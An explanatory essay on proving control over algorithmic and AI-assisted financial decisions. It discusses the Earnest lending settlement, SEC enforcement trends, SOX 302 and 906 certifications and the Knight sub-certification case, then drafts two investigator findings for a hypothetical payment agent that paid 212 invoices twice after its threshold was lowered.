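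The clearest case about AI involves Earnest, a student lender, although the case defines AI broadly. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC* defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that the company used for automated loan decisions. One of the central models began as a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen. Earnest settled in July 2025, according to the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them, so they show what an enforcer looked for rather than what Earnest did.

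The alleged failures fall under all three findings. Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups of applicants, which is a missing control. Its policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to a model's recommendation, but until 2018 loan officers overrode the models at their own discretion. Another policy required staff to certify each new lending criterion to the compliance officer, who never received a certificate.

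Earnest also did not routinely record how its officers decided on overrides. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. An officer might have had a good reason for the difference, but without a record the company could not show it. Human discretion made control harder to prove here, because a scorecard would at least have treated similar applications alike.

The notices to rejected applicants had a related problem. Loan officers chose reasons from a menu that left out some of the factors in the models, such as the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. When a later model failed to generate a reason, an employee had to work out why the system had rejected the application without being able to see how it had produced that result.

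Under the settlement, Earnest must document every algorithmic lending decision and keep the records for four years. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, and the outcome. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their settings and the dates each was in use.

### Enforcement in 2026

SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71%. A listed company that loses $1.9 million to duplicate payments is probably less likely to face an SEC enforcement action than it would have been a few years ago.

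That is a poor reason to keep weaker records. WilmerHale reports that the SEC's leaders have told staff they want more cases within their priorities, and that they regard the past year as a starting point. The agency is also using analytics and AI to find problems in financial reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFOs’ Old Controls Face an SEC Armed With AI* (2026). The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so officials with different priorities could still examine a 2026 report in 2031, when a missing approval would be even harder to reconstruct.

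### What executives certify under sections 302 and 906

Finance executives need evidence of control before any regulator asks, because they sign for it personally. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify several things:

- They have reviewed the report and, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or misleading omission.
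- To their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances in all material respects.
- They are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, which get important information to the people who decide what to publish, and for its internal control over financial reporting.
- They have evaluated the disclosure controls, and the report gives their conclusions and any material change in internal control over financial reporting.
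- They have told the auditor and audit committee about significant deficiencies, material weaknesses, and any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in these controls.

Section 906 requires a shorter certification that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

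Neither section mentions AI. The SEC prescribes the wording of the section 302 certification, so an officer can't add an exception for figures the agent produced. Any reservation has to appear in the report itself, for example in the conclusion about controls.

To sign honestly, an officer needs a basis for believing the figures, but doesn't need to understand how the model works. Suppose a distributor uses a language model to read customers' emails and payment histories, and the model estimates that $6.2 million of what the company is owed won't be collected. If a conventional calculation gives $5.8 million to $6.5 million, and the model's last eight estimates were close to the actual losses, the finance chief has good reason to accept the figure. If she has only the model's own explanation, she is certifying a figure that nobody has checked.

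The figures can be correct even if the controls are unsound. Suppose that in July the distributor searches all its payments, finds the 212 duplicates and records the $1.9 million as money suppliers owe it, less any amount it doesn't expect to recover. The accounts for April to June may then be right, and the finance chief can say so in the quarterly report in August. She still has to consider whether the missing approval is serious enough to report to the auditor and audit committee, and whether lowering the threshold was a material change in internal control, which the quarterly report would have to disclose.

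If no one discovers the duplicates until September, her August certification may be wrong without being a crime, because the penalties depend on what she knew. But deliberately avoiding the subject would be dangerous, because by signing she also accepts responsibility for controls designed to bring material information to her attention.

Many executives rely on sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign for their own areas, but Knight's experience suggests caution. Its chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012 after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. The market access rule required a certification that the controls complied, but the text stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Although the error was unintentional and the chief executive didn't notice it, the SEC found a violation because a firm can have such processes without its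 controls meeting the rule.

More importantly, all nine people believed that Knight complied, and it did not. Eight signatures add little if nobody behind them has tested the controls. A finance chief whose figures depend on AI could ask each manager for evidence along with the signature:

- A list of the figures that depend on AI output, and what supports each one apart from that output.
- Every change to a model, prompt or threshold during the quarter, with the name of the approver.
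- Coverage evidence, such as a match between the payment log and the bank statements.
- The errors that people found, including those that cost nothing.

At the distributor, the second item would have exposed the blank approval on 14 May even if nobody had yet found a duplicate.

### The two findings on the payment agent

Suppose again that the distributor's policy required the controller to approve every new threshold, and that all 212 duplicates were among 2,000 automatic payments scoring from 0.90 up to 0.95. An investigator who found her approval on record might write:

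> The controller approved a threshold of 0.90 at 9:40 on 14 May, and the software applied it at 10:05. The approvals register, which the payments team cannot edit, records the exact value and includes a trial of 20 invoices with no duplicates. The approval control operated for this change. The trial was too small to support the decision, and the approval included no date for checking the results. The company had no adequate control against duplicate payments, because nobody searched paid invoices for repeats. It paid 212 invoices twice, at a cost of $1.9 million.

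This finding does not rely on hindsight, because anyone could have calculated on 14 May that a trial of 20 invoices with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The controller can use the record to answer a charge that she let someone change the threshold without authority, but it also shows how little evidence she had.

Without the approval on record, the investigator might write:

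Someone using a shared administrator login lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 at 10:05 on 14 May. The controller recalls approving the change, but no record from the time shows whether she did, and the approvals register is incomplete. The company cannot show whether the approval control operated, or what evidence anyone considered. It also had no adequate control against duplicate payments, because nobody searched paid invoices for repeats. It paid 212 invoices twice, at a cost of $1.9 million.

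The loss and the missing search for duplicates are the same in both findings, but only the first establishes that the company had authorised the 1,788 correct payments in that range. The auditor would have to consider this difference when grading the weakness.

The second finding also leaves open the possibility, much less likely under the first, that somebody lowered the threshold on purpose so that a supplier would be paid twice. The company would have to investigate possible fraud, starting with who had the login and which suppliers benefited. Its executives would have to tell the auditor about any fraud involving people with a significant role in the controls.

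The second finding could still change if someone found the controller's approval in September in an old email and the mail provider's copy confirmed the email's date and content.
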